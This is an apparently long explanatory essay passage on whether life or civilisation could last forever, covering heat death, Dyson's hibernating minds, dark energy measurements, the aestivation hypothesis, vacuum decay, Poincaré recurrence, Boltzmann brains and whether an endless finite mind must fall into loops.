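Suppose a machine has 1,000 parts, each with a 1% chance of failing in any year, and runs only when all of them work. Its parts can be working or broken in about 10³⁰¹ combinations, and the machine runs in exactly one. Without repairs, it would have about one chance in 23,000 of getting through its first year, and after 500 years more than 99% of its parts would be broken. A mechanic who fixes each failure within a day would make about ten repairs a year and keep the machine running on roughly 97% of days, even though only one combination lets it run.

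Therefore, if a civilisation's repairs never stop, the rarity argument doesn't prove that the civilisation must end. Whether something could destroy the repairers depends on the hazard, but repairs could also stop because no free energy is left.

### Heat death

The fuel argument goes back to 1852, when William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, described a universal tendency for mechanical energy to dissipate. An engine gets work from heat flowing from something hot to something cold. With steam at 450 K (kelvins count degrees from absolute zero) and surroundings at 300 K, a perfect engine turns a third of the heat into work. With the hot side at 303 K, it turns only 1% into work. When the temperatures are equal, it gets no work, even though all the energy still exists. If temperatures even out everywhere, no engine or organism can run. Physicists call this state the heat death of the universe.

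*Who Will Read the Encyclopedia Galactica?* (Nielsen, 2015) uses a timetable from modern cosmology by the astrophysicists Fred Adams and Greg Laughlin. Stars shine until the universe is about 10¹⁴ years old, and their remains dominate until it is about 10³⁹ years old. Black holes last until about 10¹⁰⁰ years, slowly losing mass as radiation. After that, little is left but thin, cold radiation.

Azarian doubts that this must end in equilibrium. In the 1960s the cosmologist David Layzer pointed out that expansion can raise the maximum possible entropy of the universe faster than its actual entropy rises, in which case the universe would never reach that maximum. The biologist Stuart Kauffman infers that there will always be more than enough free energy. But a civilisation can use only the energy it can collect. A star that recedes too fast for anyone to catch is still hotter than the space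 around it, yet it can't power anything here. It therefore matters whether a finite store of energy could last for ever.

### Thinking for ever on a finite store

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that minds could survive forever on a finite store of energy. He assumed that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain and not on what it is made of, so minds could move into colder and colder bodies, which use less energy. If minds needed flesh and blood, they would have to stay warm, so they would use energy at a steady rate and eventually exhaust any finite store.

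A colder mind uses less energy because it thinks more slowly and each thought gives off less heat. Its speed of thought and the heat per thought are both proportional to its temperature *T*, so its total thought is proportional to the integral of *T* over time, and its total energy use to the integral of *T*².

If *T* falls as 1/*t*, where *t* is the age of the universe, the temperature halves whenever that age doubles. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before but happens at half the temperature, so the mind does the same amount of thinking with half as much energy. If it uses half of its store in the first doubling, a quarter in the next, an eighth in the one after, and so on, the store never runs out and the amount of thought grows without limit. The integral for thought behaves like the sum of the hazards 1/(*t* + 1), which is infinite, and the integral for energy behaves like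 the sum of the hazards 1/(*t* + 1)², which is finite.

The need to get rid of heat limits how far a mind can cool. Dyson showed that a body with a fixed number of electrons can radiate heat no faster than a constant times the cube of its temperature. At half the temperature, a mind produces a quarter as much heat but can radiate only an eighth as much, so below some temperature it produces heat faster than it can radiate it and warms up again. Dyson's formula gives a limit of about 10⁻²¹ K for a society as complex as ours with as many electrons as the Earth's biosphere. A society that can't cool any further uses energy at a steady rate and eventually exhausts its store.

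Dyson's remedy was for the society to hibernate, thinking only part of the time but radiating heat continuously. If the share of time it spends awake falls in proportion to its temperature *T*, its average heat production falls as *T*³, as does the maximum heat it can radiate. Its average rate of thought is then proportional to *T*², and its average rate of energy use to *T*³. If *T* falls with time *t* as 1/*t*ᵖ, total thought is infinite when *p* is at most 1/2, and total energy use is finite when *p* is above 1/3. Dyson chose *p* = 3/8.

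On that schedule, a society that starts at 300 K today would have cooled to about 9.5 K when the universe was 10,000 times its present age. It would then be awake about 3% of the time and would have had about 500 billion years of experience, measured at today's pace of thought. It would have used 68% of all the energy it would ever need, and the remaining 32% would last forever. Dyson calculated that a society as complex as present humanity would need, in total, about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

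### What acceleration changes

Dyson's calculation was for a universe whose expansion keeps slowing down. In 1998 two teams of astronomers reported that the expansion is speeding up. The simplest explanation is a *cosmological constant*, an energy of empty space whose density never changes.

A cosmological constant limits the energy within reach. Krauss and Starkman estimate in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000) that a signal we send today can never reach anything now more than about 18 billion light years away. Within 150 billion years, the expansion will have stretched light from everything outside our local supercluster of galaxies more than 5,000-fold, and every further 150 billion years will stretch it more than 5,000-fold again.

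They argue that the collectable energy is finite even without a cosmological constant. Matter thins out as space expands, and a mining machine's gravity can pull it in only from a limited distance. Radiation thins out too, and even a black hole that swallowed all the radiation it met would collect a finite amount unless its initial mass were thousands of times that of the visible universe.

Dyson's scheme needs only a finite store of energy, so this limit alone doesn't defeat it. The more serious problem is that a cosmological constant fills space with very faint radiation at a fixed temperature. *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, by Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, gives this temperature as about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. Keeping a mind colder than this takes more free energy than it saves. Every thought therefore requires some minimum amount of energy, and a finite store can power only a finite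 number of thoughts, however long the thinker sleeps between them.

That number could still be enormous. If a society as complex as ours turned the whole mass of the Sun into energy and used it at 300 K, it could last roughly 10²⁷ years. At the minimum temperature, the same energy would provide at most about 10⁵⁹ years of experience at today's pace.

Overbye (2002), in *The Universe Might Last Forever, Astronomers Say, but Life Might Not*, reports that Dyson agreed life must end in an accelerating universe, and *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites him on the same point in 2004. He continued to dispute the claim that life must also end in a universe that doesn't accelerate.

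### Alarm clocks and energy ladders

One of Krauss and Starkman's two main objections for that universe concerns the alarm clock that has to wake a hibernating society. The clock needs power, and every clock has some chance of failing. If that chance is one in a million at each waking, the society will wake about a million times on average before it stays asleep forever.

Spare clocks would help, as backup copies do, but a finite supply of matter limits how many the society could build. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of time, so the society would take an extremely long time to reach that limit.

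Their other objection comes from quantum mechanics. A finite system has a finite number of separate energy levels. Each thought that gives off heat takes the thinker down at least one level, so a finite thinker can have only finitely many such thoughts.

A computer can avoid giving off heat if it works very slowly and never erases anything. But a society with finite memory must eventually erase old data to record anything new. If it never erases, it can only keep reshuffling the same data, which Krauss and Starkman don't count as life.

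Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, replied that both sides were right about different kinds of life. Digital life stores information in separate states with fixed energy gaps between them. Once its temperature is far below the smallest gap, it can no longer change state, so it dies. Analog life stores information in quantities that vary continuously, such as the positions of dust grains in a huge cloud held together by electric and magnetic forces, an example Dyson took from Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*. The cloud spreads out as it cools, so each grain keeps gaining possible states. Their number rises with the cloud's size to the power 3/2, so a cloud 100 times wider gives each grain 1,000 times as many states.

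This reply removes the assumption that the thinker has a fixed set of states, but it doesn't show that a cloud of dust could think. Krauss told Overbye that nobody knows whether such a life form can exist. The cloud must also keep cooling and spreading, which a cosmological constant would prevent.

### Waiting for a colder universe

If the store of energy is finite, a civilisation might want to get as much use from it as possible. Sandberg and colleagues propose that advanced civilisations may already be doing this, and that this explains why we see none. On their *aestivation hypothesis* (aestivation is sleeping through a hot season), such civilisations gather resources early and then sleep until the universe is colder.

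Under Landauer's limit, erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. The cosmic background radiation, now at about 3 K, will cool to the minimum temperature in about 1.4 trillion years. The same amount of energy will then be enough for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it is today, so the mass of the Earth would power more computation than the mass of the whole observable universe would now.

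The table shows what a civilisation could do with the ordinary matter of one supercluster. Faster use would raise the temperature, so each erasure would take more energy.

| How it spends the energy | Working temperature | Bits it can erase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At today's background temperature | 3 K | about 10⁸⁵ |
| Over 10³³ years, in case protons then decay | 0.0000076 K | about 10⁹⁰ |
| Over 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years, at the power of a large power station | 0.00000001 K | about 10⁹³ |
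| As slowly as the background allows | about 10⁻³⁰ K | about 10¹¹⁵ |

The paper gives 10⁸⁰ for the 10³³-year plan, but its formula yields 10⁹⁰. In the slowest plan, the sleepers pause for about 10¹⁷ years after each erasure to let the heat escape. The hypothesis also needs a reason why the sleepers let the stars burn. Sandberg and colleagues point out that fusion turns only about 0.07% of a typical star's mass into radiation, so the sleepers lose little by leaving stars alone.

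Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reply in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that there is no reason to wait yet. The original argument assumes that the entropy from erasing bits must go into the cosmic background, but today's universe is full of matter below its maximum entropy that can absorb it instead. For example, a hot rock and a cold rock can run an engine that erases bits and passes their entropy to the cold rock. The number of erasures depends on how far the rocks are from equilibrium with each other, not on the temperature of the sky.

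A civilisation gains by waiting only once it has brought everything it controls to a single temperature. All it can then exploit is the temperature difference between its matter and the cooling background. By Bennett and colleagues' formula, matter at 300 K can power about 106 times as many bit erasures if the civilisation waits for the sky to cool from 3 K to 0.03 K. Even then, it could do better by enclosing some of the background radiation and using that as another reservoir, until it had put all the matter within reach to use. On this view, civilisations have a reason to take control of as much matter as they can, as soon as they can, which makes it more puzzling that we see no sign of any.

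Another reason to use energy early is that a civilisation could be destroyed while it waits. One that sleeps for 1.4 trillion years in the hope of a 10³⁰-fold gain benefits on average only if its chance of surviving the sleep is above 1 in 10³⁰. If the risk is constant, the chance of destruction must be below about 1 in 200 million per century. The probable upper limit on humanity's natural extinction risk, 0.01% per century, is about 20,000 times higher. A civilisation spread over many galaxies might be safe enough to wait, but one confined to a single planet would do better to use its energy now.

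The two papers disagree about when best to use the energy, but neither offers a way to make it last forever. Sandberg and colleagues say that errors in stored data will always need correcting, that each correction uses energy, and that the supply will eventually run out.

### Whether dark energy is constant

All these limits assume that *dark energy*, the general name for whatever drives the acceleration, is a cosmological constant. For a cosmological constant, the ratio of pressure to energy density, *w*, is exactly −1. If *w* is above −1, the energy density falls as space expands, and if *w* is below −1, it rises.

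The strongest evidence that dark energy changes over time comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe left a preferred distance between galaxies, and the apparent size of that distance in different eras shows how fast space was expanding. In March 2025 the DESI team combined maps of more than 14 million galaxies and quasars with measurements of the cosmic microwave background and of exploding stars. A changing dark energy fitted the data better than a constant one by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which catalogue of exploding stars the team used. These results are below the five standard deviations that physicists usually require before they claim a discovery.

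In November 2025 the Dark Energy Survey recalibrated the catalogue of exploding stars used for the highest figure, which fell from 4.2 to 3.2. The survey team put the odds at about five to one in favour of a changing dark energy. In their best fit, *w* is about −0.8 today and was below −1 until roughly four billion years ago, so dark energy would have strengthened until then and weakened since.

This is suggestive evidence about the past, and it can't simply be extended into the future. The fit assumes that *w* changes in a straight line as the universe grows. If that line continued, *w* would be close to zero when the universe had doubled in size, and would then rise without limit. The far future depends on how dark energy behaves in the long run, which no measurement has shown.

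| Dark energy in the far future | Minimum temperature | What it means for endless life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | stays at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K | only a finite amount of thought |
| Fades to a lower level above zero | settles above zero | more thought, but still a finite amount |
| Fades towards zero | falls towards zero | Dyson's scheme may work |
| Strengthens, with *w* fixed at −1.1 | rises | expansion tears everything apart in roughly 100 billion years |

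Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, work out the fading case. If *w* stays at any fixed value between −1 and −1/3, the expansion keeps accelerating, but the minimum temperature falls as 1/*t*. That is faster than Dyson's society needs to cool, so his scheme works again. They answer the ladder objection by arguing that states of lower and lower energy become available as the horizon grows, so a thinker never reaches the lowest one. They admit that this is speculative and that such a system may not count as finite.

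For dark energy that fades more slowly, Freese and Kinney find that the minimum temperature must fall faster than 1/*t*^(1/3). This condition depends on their assumption that the society sleeps no more than it must to shed its heat. A society that slept longer could delay each thought until it needed half as much energy as the one before, and infinitely many thoughts would then need only twice the energy of the first. As far as energy is concerned, any minimum temperature that falls towards zero is therefore low enough, however slowly it falls, although the society would still need alarm clocks that never failed.

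Freese and Kinney don't consider dark energy that strengthens over time, but their equation for the expansion rate covers it. If *w* stayed at −1.1, the rate would become infinite after roughly 100 billion years, and the expansion would pull apart galaxies, then planets, then atoms. Life would end because time itself was finite, not because a risk had repeated without limit.

Dark energy could also turn negative and make the universe collapse. Dyson found that a civilisation in a collapsing universe couldn't fit infinite thought into the time left without infinite energy. Supporters of the *omega-point* theory reply that some collapsing universes would supply unlimited energy and allow unlimited computation before the end. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) concludes that life can't last forever in most models of the universe, with or without dark energy. However, a count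 of models is weak evidence because nobody knows how likely each one is.

### Vacuum decay

Even a civilisation with unlimited energy could be destroyed by a change in empty space itself. Measured masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that space may not be in its lowest-energy state. If so, a small bubble of a lower-energy state could form at random anywhere and expand at almost the speed of light. It would arrive without warning and destroy everything made of atoms inside it.

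The physicists Anders Andreassen, William Frost and Matthew Schwartz calculated in 2018 that the universe should last about 10¹³⁹ years before its vacuum decays, and more than 10⁵⁸ years with 95% confidence. Even at the lower figure, the chance of decay in the next 10⁵⁰ years is about one in 100 million. The calculation assumes that no undiscovered particles or forces affect the result. Such particles could make the vacuum completely stable or shorten its life.

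This danger is negligible over practical periods compared with any other in this literature, but it may be decisive over unlimited time because no one knows how to reduce it. In a universe with a cosmological constant, the volume from which a bubble could reach a given place stops growing. The chance of a bubble arriving there in any given year therefore settles at a constant level, and one is certain to arrive eventually.

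Some regions may nevertheless escape for ever, because the bubbles keep expanding but the space between them expands faster. With a cosmological constant, the volume of space grows about twentyfold every 17 billion years or so. If bubbles swallow 1% of the untouched space in that time, the untouched volume still grows nearly twentyfold.

This is of limited help to a civilisation, because the new space is almost empty and accelerating expansion limits the number of galaxy clusters it can ever reach. Once these clusters are out of contact, they can't resettle one another. If settlements in a billion clusters each faced the same constant hazard, the last would on average survive about 21 times as long as a single settlement would. To survive for ever, the civilisation would need the surviving clusters to keep producing new settlements, but each cluster has only a finite store of matter and energy.

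If dark energy fades to zero, space expands more slowly than exponentially. Bubbles of decayed vacuum that keep forming at a constant rate then eventually fill all of space, and no region escapes. Dyson's scheme needs this kind of universe, so vacuum decay would eventually destroy everyone in it unless the vacuum is completely stable or its decay rate also falls fast enough.

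## Checking whether recurrence undoes permanent states

Every argument for certain doom depends on a state with no exit. In 1890 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré proved a theorem that seems to rule such states out. Under certain conditions, a closed system eventually returns as close as you like to the state it started in. Physicists call this *recurrence*. If a civilisation lived inside such a system, neither its extinction nor its safety would be permanent.

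### Why a closed system comes back

The simplest proof, a warm-up in Wallace's *Recurrence Theorems* (2013), is for a system with finitely many states. A fixed rule takes each state to the next, and no two states lead to the same one. Because the number of states is finite, the system must eventually repeat one. The first state it repeats must be the one it started in, since any other would have two different predecessors, one for each visit.

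A pack of cards behaves like this if the dealer repeats exactly the same shuffle. If the dealer cuts 52 cards into equal halves and interleaves them perfectly, always keeping the same card on top, the original order returns after eight shuffles. Other fixed shuffles can take longer, but none takes more than 180,180 repetitions. The pack has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so a system can return to its starting state long before it has passed through all its possible states.

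Wallace points out that both conditions matter. A system with infinitely many states can keep reaching new ones for ever. If two states can lead to the same one, the system can get stuck. This happens with an absorbing state, which follows both itself and the state from which the system entered it.

The positions and speeds of real particles vary continuously, so Poincaré's theorem uses volumes of states instead of numbers of states. It requires the system to be isolated, its possible states to fill a finite volume, and its dynamics to preserve volume. This last condition means that a set of states can change shape as it evolves but can't shrink or grow. Newton's laws preserve volume when there is no friction. Under these conditions, almost every state in any region returns to that region infinitely often.

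To see why, take a region and let *T* be the set of states in it that never come back. Each step moves *T* without changing its volume, and its successive positions can't overlap. If the positions after three steps and after ten steps shared a state, running both back by three steps would show a member of *T* returning to *T* after seven. Infinitely many separate sets of equal volume can fit inside a finite total volume only if each has volume zero, so *T* has volume zero. Exceptions can exist, such as a ball that rolls up a hill and comes to rest exactly at the top, but they have probability zero.

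Extinction, tyranny and utopia each correspond to a region of possible states. A system that starts outside one of these regions and later enters it will leave again with probability one, so none of these conditions is strictly permanent. A Markov chain that treats extinction as absorbing is therefore an approximation, but an excellent one over any period in which the chance of leaving extinction is negligible.

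### Near repetition and exact repetition

Friedrich Nietzsche imagined a demon who tells you that you will live your life again, unchanged, infinitely many times. The demon describes existence as an hourglass "turned over again and again, and you with it" (quoted in Carroll, Diachenko and Dulani, 2026, *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe*). Nietzsche used this idea of *eternal return* mainly to ask whether you could welcome such a life, but he also gave a physical argument for it in his notebooks. He reasoned that a finite amount of force has only finitely many arrangements, so each must recur in infinite time.

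The sociologist Georg Simmel answered in 1907 with three wheels of equal size on one axle. Each has a mark on its rim, and the marks start in line. Wheel B turns twice as fast as wheel A, and wheel C turns at 1/π times the speed of A. The marks on A and B line up only when A has made a whole number of turns, say *m*. By then C has made *m*/π turns, and its mark is in line only if that is also a whole number. That is impossible, because π is not a ratio of whole numbers. The starting alignment therefore never returns, even though the machine has only three moving parts and turns for ever.

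The marks do come close to lining up again, as Poincaré's theorem implies. After 22 turns of A, C's mark is about one degree out of line, and after 355 turns, about three thousandths of a degree. Nietzsche's conclusion would follow if the world had finitely many states and a one-to-one rule, but a finite number of things can have infinitely many arrangements. Anyone who claims exact repetition must show that the possible states are finite in number or that the rates of change are in whole-number ratios, as they would be if C turned at a third of A's speed.

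### Zermelo's objection

In 1896 Ernst Zermelo used Poincaré's theorem to attack Boltzmann's explanation of the second law. If a gas must return to near its starting state, its entropy must eventually fall, but Zermelo took the second law to be absolute, so he concluded that moving particles couldn't explain heat. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (Carroll, 2017) recounts that Poincaré had already noticed the problem, remarking that anyone who wanted to see heat pass from a cold body to a warm one would need only "a little patience".

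Boltzmann replied to Zermelo that the second law holds with overwhelming probability, and that nobody would live to see an exception. He estimated that a cubic centimetre of air would take about 10^(10¹⁹) seconds to return to its starting state. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) objects that the length of the wait is irrelevant, because Zermelo was asking whether the law and the mechanics are compatible in principle. Boltzmann's reply concedes that entropy will fall one day, which is what matters for a claim about permanence. People who argue that doom is certain because time is unlimited can't dismiss recurrence for being slow, since their own conclusion may take just as long to come true.

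Boltzmann also suggested two explanations for why entropy is low now. The first, which is close to the modern view, was that the universe started in a very improbable state. The second, which he credited to his assistant Dr Schuetz, was that the universe as a whole is in equilibrium and we live in a region that has temporarily fluctuated away from it.

### How long a return takes

In 1947 the mathematician Mark Kac showed that the average time a system takes to return to a set of states is inversely proportional to the size of the set, as *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) explains. Suppose the system eventually explores all its possible states, and the set makes up a share *p* of them. In the long run the system then spends a share *p* of its steps in the set, so successive visits are 1/*p* steps apart on average.

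Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest invented a game in 1907 that makes this easy to calculate. One urn starts with 100 numbered balls and the other starts empty. Each step moves one ball, chosen at random, to the other urn. After 200 steps, the first urn holds about 51 balls on average. In the long run all 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements are equally common, and only one of them has every ball in the first urn. The average time between returns to that arrangement is therefore 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

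| Balls in the first urn | Share of the time | Average return time, in steps | At a billion steps a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 8% | 13 | 13 billionths of a second |
| 60 | 1.1% | 92 | 92 billionths of a second |
| 75 | 0.00002% | 5 million | 5 thousandths of a second |
| 90 | about 1 in 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 years |
| 100 | about 1 in 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Return times vary widely around the average. The first step always moves one ball out, and there is a 1% chance that the next step puts it back. But once the balls have mixed, the wait is on the order of 10³⁰ steps. The table also shows that small departures from equilibrium are far more common than large ones.

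### Whether the universe meets the conditions

A particle moving freely through empty space never comes back. Random motion doesn't guarantee a return either if there is unlimited room. A random walk on an endless three-dimensional grid has only about a 34% chance of ever revisiting its starting point. If the universe expands without limit and has no upper bound on its number of possible states, Poincaré's theorem doesn't apply, and extinction could last forever.

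A cosmological constant may restore the bound. It surrounds every observer with a horizon, and nothing beyond the horizon can ever reach them. Physicists assign a maximum entropy of roughly 10¹²⁰ to the region inside. If entropy is the logarithm of the number of states, the region has about e^(10¹²⁰) states, a finite number.

In *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant* (2002), Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Leonard Susskind showed that recurrence is inevitable under three assumptions: the cosmological constant is permanent, an observer's region is a complete quantum system unaffected by anything outside it, and the region's evolution is *unitary*, which is the quantum counterpart of preserving volume. The region sits in near-empty equilibrium for about e^(10¹²⁰) years, a number so large that converting it to seconds would make no visible difference. Then a fluctuation restores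 conditions like those of the early universe, and the process starts again with slightly different details.

Dyson and colleagues found this alarming because most worlds that arose this way would not look like ours. About e^(10¹⁰⁰) detailed states look like our present universe, but only about e^(10¹⁰) of those could have grown from the smooth, low-entropy beginning that cosmologists infer. Nearly all the others arose through a long series of coincidences. Worlds that support life but look different are more common still. In one of the paper's examples, the microwave background is 10 degrees above absolute zero instead of 2.7, but the chemical elements are the same as here. In a normal history, the extra heat would have destroyed the early atomic nuclei, yet such worlds would greatly outnumber ours. They suggested that the most sensible conclusion may be that our universe has no permanent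 cosmological constant.

Other physicists doubt that such a region would last long enough to recur. *The Trouble with de Sitter Space* finds that finite entropy is incompatible with the exact symmetry of de Sitter space, an eternal universe of this type, and speculates that instabilities may always destroy it before it recurs. *Quantum Exclusion of Positive Cosmological Constant?* (2014) also argues that it can't last that long.

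In the most recent challenge, *Matrix Multiverses Meet Multiple Mythologies*, Sidan A, Banks and Fischler (2026) argue that no experiment could observe a recurrence even in principle, because nothing that can keep a reliable record lasts long enough. The largest known superclusters of galaxies, for example, should collapse into black holes within 10²⁰ to 10³⁰ years. They also describe a mathematical model in which universes like ours sit inside black holes in a much larger universe and merge with their surroundings long before they could recur. Nobody inside such a universe could tell beforehand that it would merge.

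They add that even a system with finitely many quantum dimensions need not recur if the law governing it changes over time. But a changing law doesn't by itself prevent a return. If a dealer keeps shuffling a 52-card pack at random, the original order comes back with probability one, after about 8 × 10⁶⁷ shuffles on average. The decay in their model is therefore a stronger reason to doubt recurrence than the changing law.

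### Boltzmann brains

In 1931, the astronomer Arthur Eddington found the flaw in Boltzmann's fluctuation idea. Large fluctuations are exponentially rarer than small ones, so if observers exist because of a fluctuation, it should be the smallest one that can produce them. That would be something like a lone brain, rather than a galaxy or even a planet. The brain would form by chance, with memories of a life it never had, and die almost at once. Physicists call such brains *Boltzmann brains*.

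Carroll estimates that a brain needs at least 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons, and that assembling them by chance from the faint radiation of the far future would lower the entropy by about 10⁶⁶. So a universe that lasts only as long as ours has so far would contain practically no such brains. He estimates that one that lasted for a full recurrence time would contain about e^(10¹²²) of them, compared with between 10¹¹ and 10¹²⁴ ordinary observers.

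| Event | Rough wait in years |
| --- | --- |
| Vacuum decay, if space is unstable | 10¹³⁹ |
| A brain forms by chance | 10^(10⁶⁶) |
| An observer's region returns to its early state | 10^(10¹²⁰) |

On these figures, vacuum decay would destroy any particular region long before a brain formed there. But Carroll notes that unless decay is much faster, some space always escapes the bubbles, which leaves room for an unlimited number of brains elsewhere. He also proposes a solution from quantum theory, in which empty space settles into a state that doesn't change, so nothing happens in it and no brains form. This solution depends on a disputed view of what counts as something happening in quantum mechanics. It fails if the space of quantum states has a finite number of dimensions, because the system then never settles completely.

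Carroll objects that believing in a universe full of Boltzmann brains is *cognitively unstable*. If you accept the theory, you should conclude that you are probably a fluctuation and that your memories of the experiments supporting it are probably false. The theory might still be true, but nobody could have good reason to believe it. This is a problem for anyone who takes comfort in recurrence, because a universe that randomly rebuilds lost civilisations would produce vastly more isolated brains than civilisations.

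Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, trace the dispute to an unstated choice about which moment's entropy to take as given. They treat entropy as a random process that looks the same forwards and backwards in time. If you assume only today's low entropy, the process implies that entropy was probably higher yesterday, so we are a fluctuation. If you assume low entropy at the Big Bang instead, you get the normal past and the second law. You could equally start from the year 1000 and infer that all earlier history is an illusion. They argue that physics alone can't settle which starting point is right, and they don't take a side. They also point out that our confidence in the laws of physics rests on trusting our records. Doubting those records therefore undermines the laws that predict Boltzmann brains,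 and if we trust the records we have no reason to believe in the brains.

Two other replies question the counting. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) argues that gravity changes which states are likely. Brains are clumps of matter, and gravity makes clumps much more likely near stars and planets than in a smooth gas. This helps with the early universe, but it is less clear how it helps in a far future without stars. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that the problem has little to do with cosmology. Without some prior preference among hypotheses, we would have to conclude that we are probably Boltzmann brains even if the universe contained none. A suitably general preference for simple hypotheses would lead observers to regard themselves as ordinary even in a universe full of Boltzmann brains, so on this view the number of brains a theory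 predicts is no reason to reject it.

Carroll and his co-authors have since proposed a quantum version of the perfect shuffle, a universe that recurs without Boltzmann brains outnumbering ordinary observers. If the gaps between a system's energy levels are all whole-number multiples of one unit, the system repeats exactly, and it may do so long before it has passed through most of its possible states. They simulated a small system with 111 dimensions, starting at minimum entropy. It spent most of each cycle near equilibrium, with small fluctuations, and then returned exactly to its starting state. In a universe like ours, ordinary observers would outnumber Boltzmann brains if the cycle were shorter than about e^(10⁶⁶) years.

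The drawback is that the energy levels must all be whole-number multiples of one unit, as the speeds of Simmel's wheels would have to be. Carroll and colleagues note that such multiples can approximate any finite list of energies as closely as you like. But a closer fit generally needs a smaller unit, which means a longer cycle and more time for brains to form. Carroll and colleagues also haven't yet explained how space and time would emerge from such a system.

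### Whom recurrence helps

If the universe does recur, the theorem supports half of the argument for certain doom. A system that started without a civilisation must return to a state without one, so existential security would be temporary and no civilisation would have any chance of lasting for ever. The other half of the argument fails because the end wouldn't be permanent either.

Nearly all the time in between would be empty. In the Ehrenfest game, the first urn holds between 40 and 60 balls about 96% of the time. For a system as large as the universe, the concentration near equilibrium is far stronger. *de Sitter equilibrium as a fundamental framework for cosmology* (2009) gives the same rule as Kac's result, that the share of time a finite system spends in a fluctuation equals the fluctuation's share of the possible states.

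What comes back may also have no connection with what was lost. Carroll gives the example of a photograph of a birthday party, which is normally evidence that the party took place. If it formed by chance, there was almost certainly no party. *The Thermodynamic Arrow* makes the same point about literature. In Boltzmann's picture, worlds that contain Shakespeare's texts are much more common than worlds that also had a sixteenth century in which someone could write them.

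Someone who thinks a person is a pattern can say that you would survive if a perfect duplicate of you formed by chance in the distant future. People stop thinking under a deep anaesthetic and wake as the same people, so a gap doesn't end them. If a machine recorded every atom of a dying patient and rebuilt the body a century later, many would say that the patient had survived. A duplicate of that patient formed by chance would have the same memories and plans, and would notice no gap.

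Unlike the chance duplicate, however, the rebuilt patient exists because of the original. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), accepted even strange causes of survival, such as a scanner that destroys one body and builds another, but he still required later memories to depend on the earlier experiences. A duplicate produced by a fluctuation lacks that link, because it would have formed even if you had never lived. There would also be far more near-duplicates than exact ones, some of them remembering a different childhood, and nothing would single out one as your continuation. A defender of the pattern view could accept all the close ones as continuations, but most would be lone brains that die within moments.

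If the laws are deterministic, a failed civilisation that returns exactly as it was will make the same mistakes and fail again, as it would in every cycle of the universe that Carroll and colleagues describe. Only an inexact return gives it a chance to succeed, and the larger the differences, the harder it is to say that the same civilisation has returned.

Recurrence would bring back both flourishing and miserable civilisations. People who care more about how much good there is in the world than about who survives could welcome the flourishing ones, even if they had no link to ours. But if the system explores all its states, the share of time it spends in each condition depends only on how many states that condition has, so nothing anyone does can change it. The prospect of recurrence therefore gives no reason to choose a safe plan over a reckless one, or the reverse. People can still affect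 how long the present civilisation lasts, and how well it goes, before the long equilibrium begins.

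## Deciding whether endless life must become stasis or repetition

Even in a universe that never recurs, a mind that lived for ever might end up repeating itself because its memory is limited. Suppose a mind is deterministic, receives nothing from outside, and has *n* bits of memory, counting everything that affects what it does next. It has at most 2ⁿ possible states, so it must return to an earlier one within 2ⁿ steps. Because each state determines the next, the mind then repeats the same loop for ever, or stays in a single state if it has halted.

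A mind with three bits has eight states, numbered 0 to 7. If its rule is to square the number, add 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by 8, then starting from 0 it goes to 1, 2, 5, 2, 5 and so on. It never gets back to 0, because 1 and 5 both lead to 2. The systems in Poincaré's theorem return to near their starting point, but a mind that forgets may never return to its own. It also can't count its trips round the loop, because the count would be part of its memory and would make each trip different.

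A mind with only 300 bits that takes a billion steps a second could run for up to 6 × 10⁷³ years before it repeats a state and starts to loop. If the rule that sets its next state were picked at random, the first repeat would typically come after about 6 × 10²⁸ years.

### What it takes to avoid a loop

| What the mind has | Must it return to old states? | Must it end up in a loop? |
| --- | --- | --- |
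| Fixed memory and no input | yes | yes |
| Fixed memory and random steps | yes | no |
| Fixed memory and endless varied input | yes | no |
| Memory that grows without limit | no | no |

A one-bit mind that copies the digits of 0.101001000100001… from its input never settles into a repeating pattern, even though it has only two states. Input can therefore prevent a loop, but it can't give a mind of fixed size an endless supply of new states. The input must come from a source that never loops. If the surroundings are finite and deterministic too, the mind and its surroundings form a larger closed system, which must loop.

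Random steps also break the loop, but if their odds are fixed and the mind can always reach a state in which it stops for good, it will eventually stop with probability one.

A mind can avoid returning to old states forever only if its memory keeps growing, but the growth can be slow. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible states, so 100 bits are enough for about 10³⁰ different steps. Remembering what happened takes much more memory. A diary that records one new bit at every step would need about 10³⁰ bits to cover the same number of steps.

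If dark energy is constant, a civilisation can reach only a finite amount of matter and energy, so its memory must eventually stop growing. But it would probably run out of energy long before it ran out of new states. By Sandberg and colleagues' figures, a whole supercluster could power about 10¹¹⁵ bit erasures, while a mind with only a thousand bits has about 10³⁰¹ states. If each step erases at least one bit, such a mind would run out of energy before it had to repeat itself. Forced repetition therefore matters mainly in a universe that allows unlimited thought, though a badly designed mind could get stuck much earlier.

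### The Immortal's Dilemma

In a 2015 post on his blog, The Splintered Mind, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel described what he called the Immortal's Dilemma. Someone who lives for ever must either repeat the same experiences endlessly without remembering them, or keep having new ones until they become so strange that it is doubtful whether the later being is still the same person.

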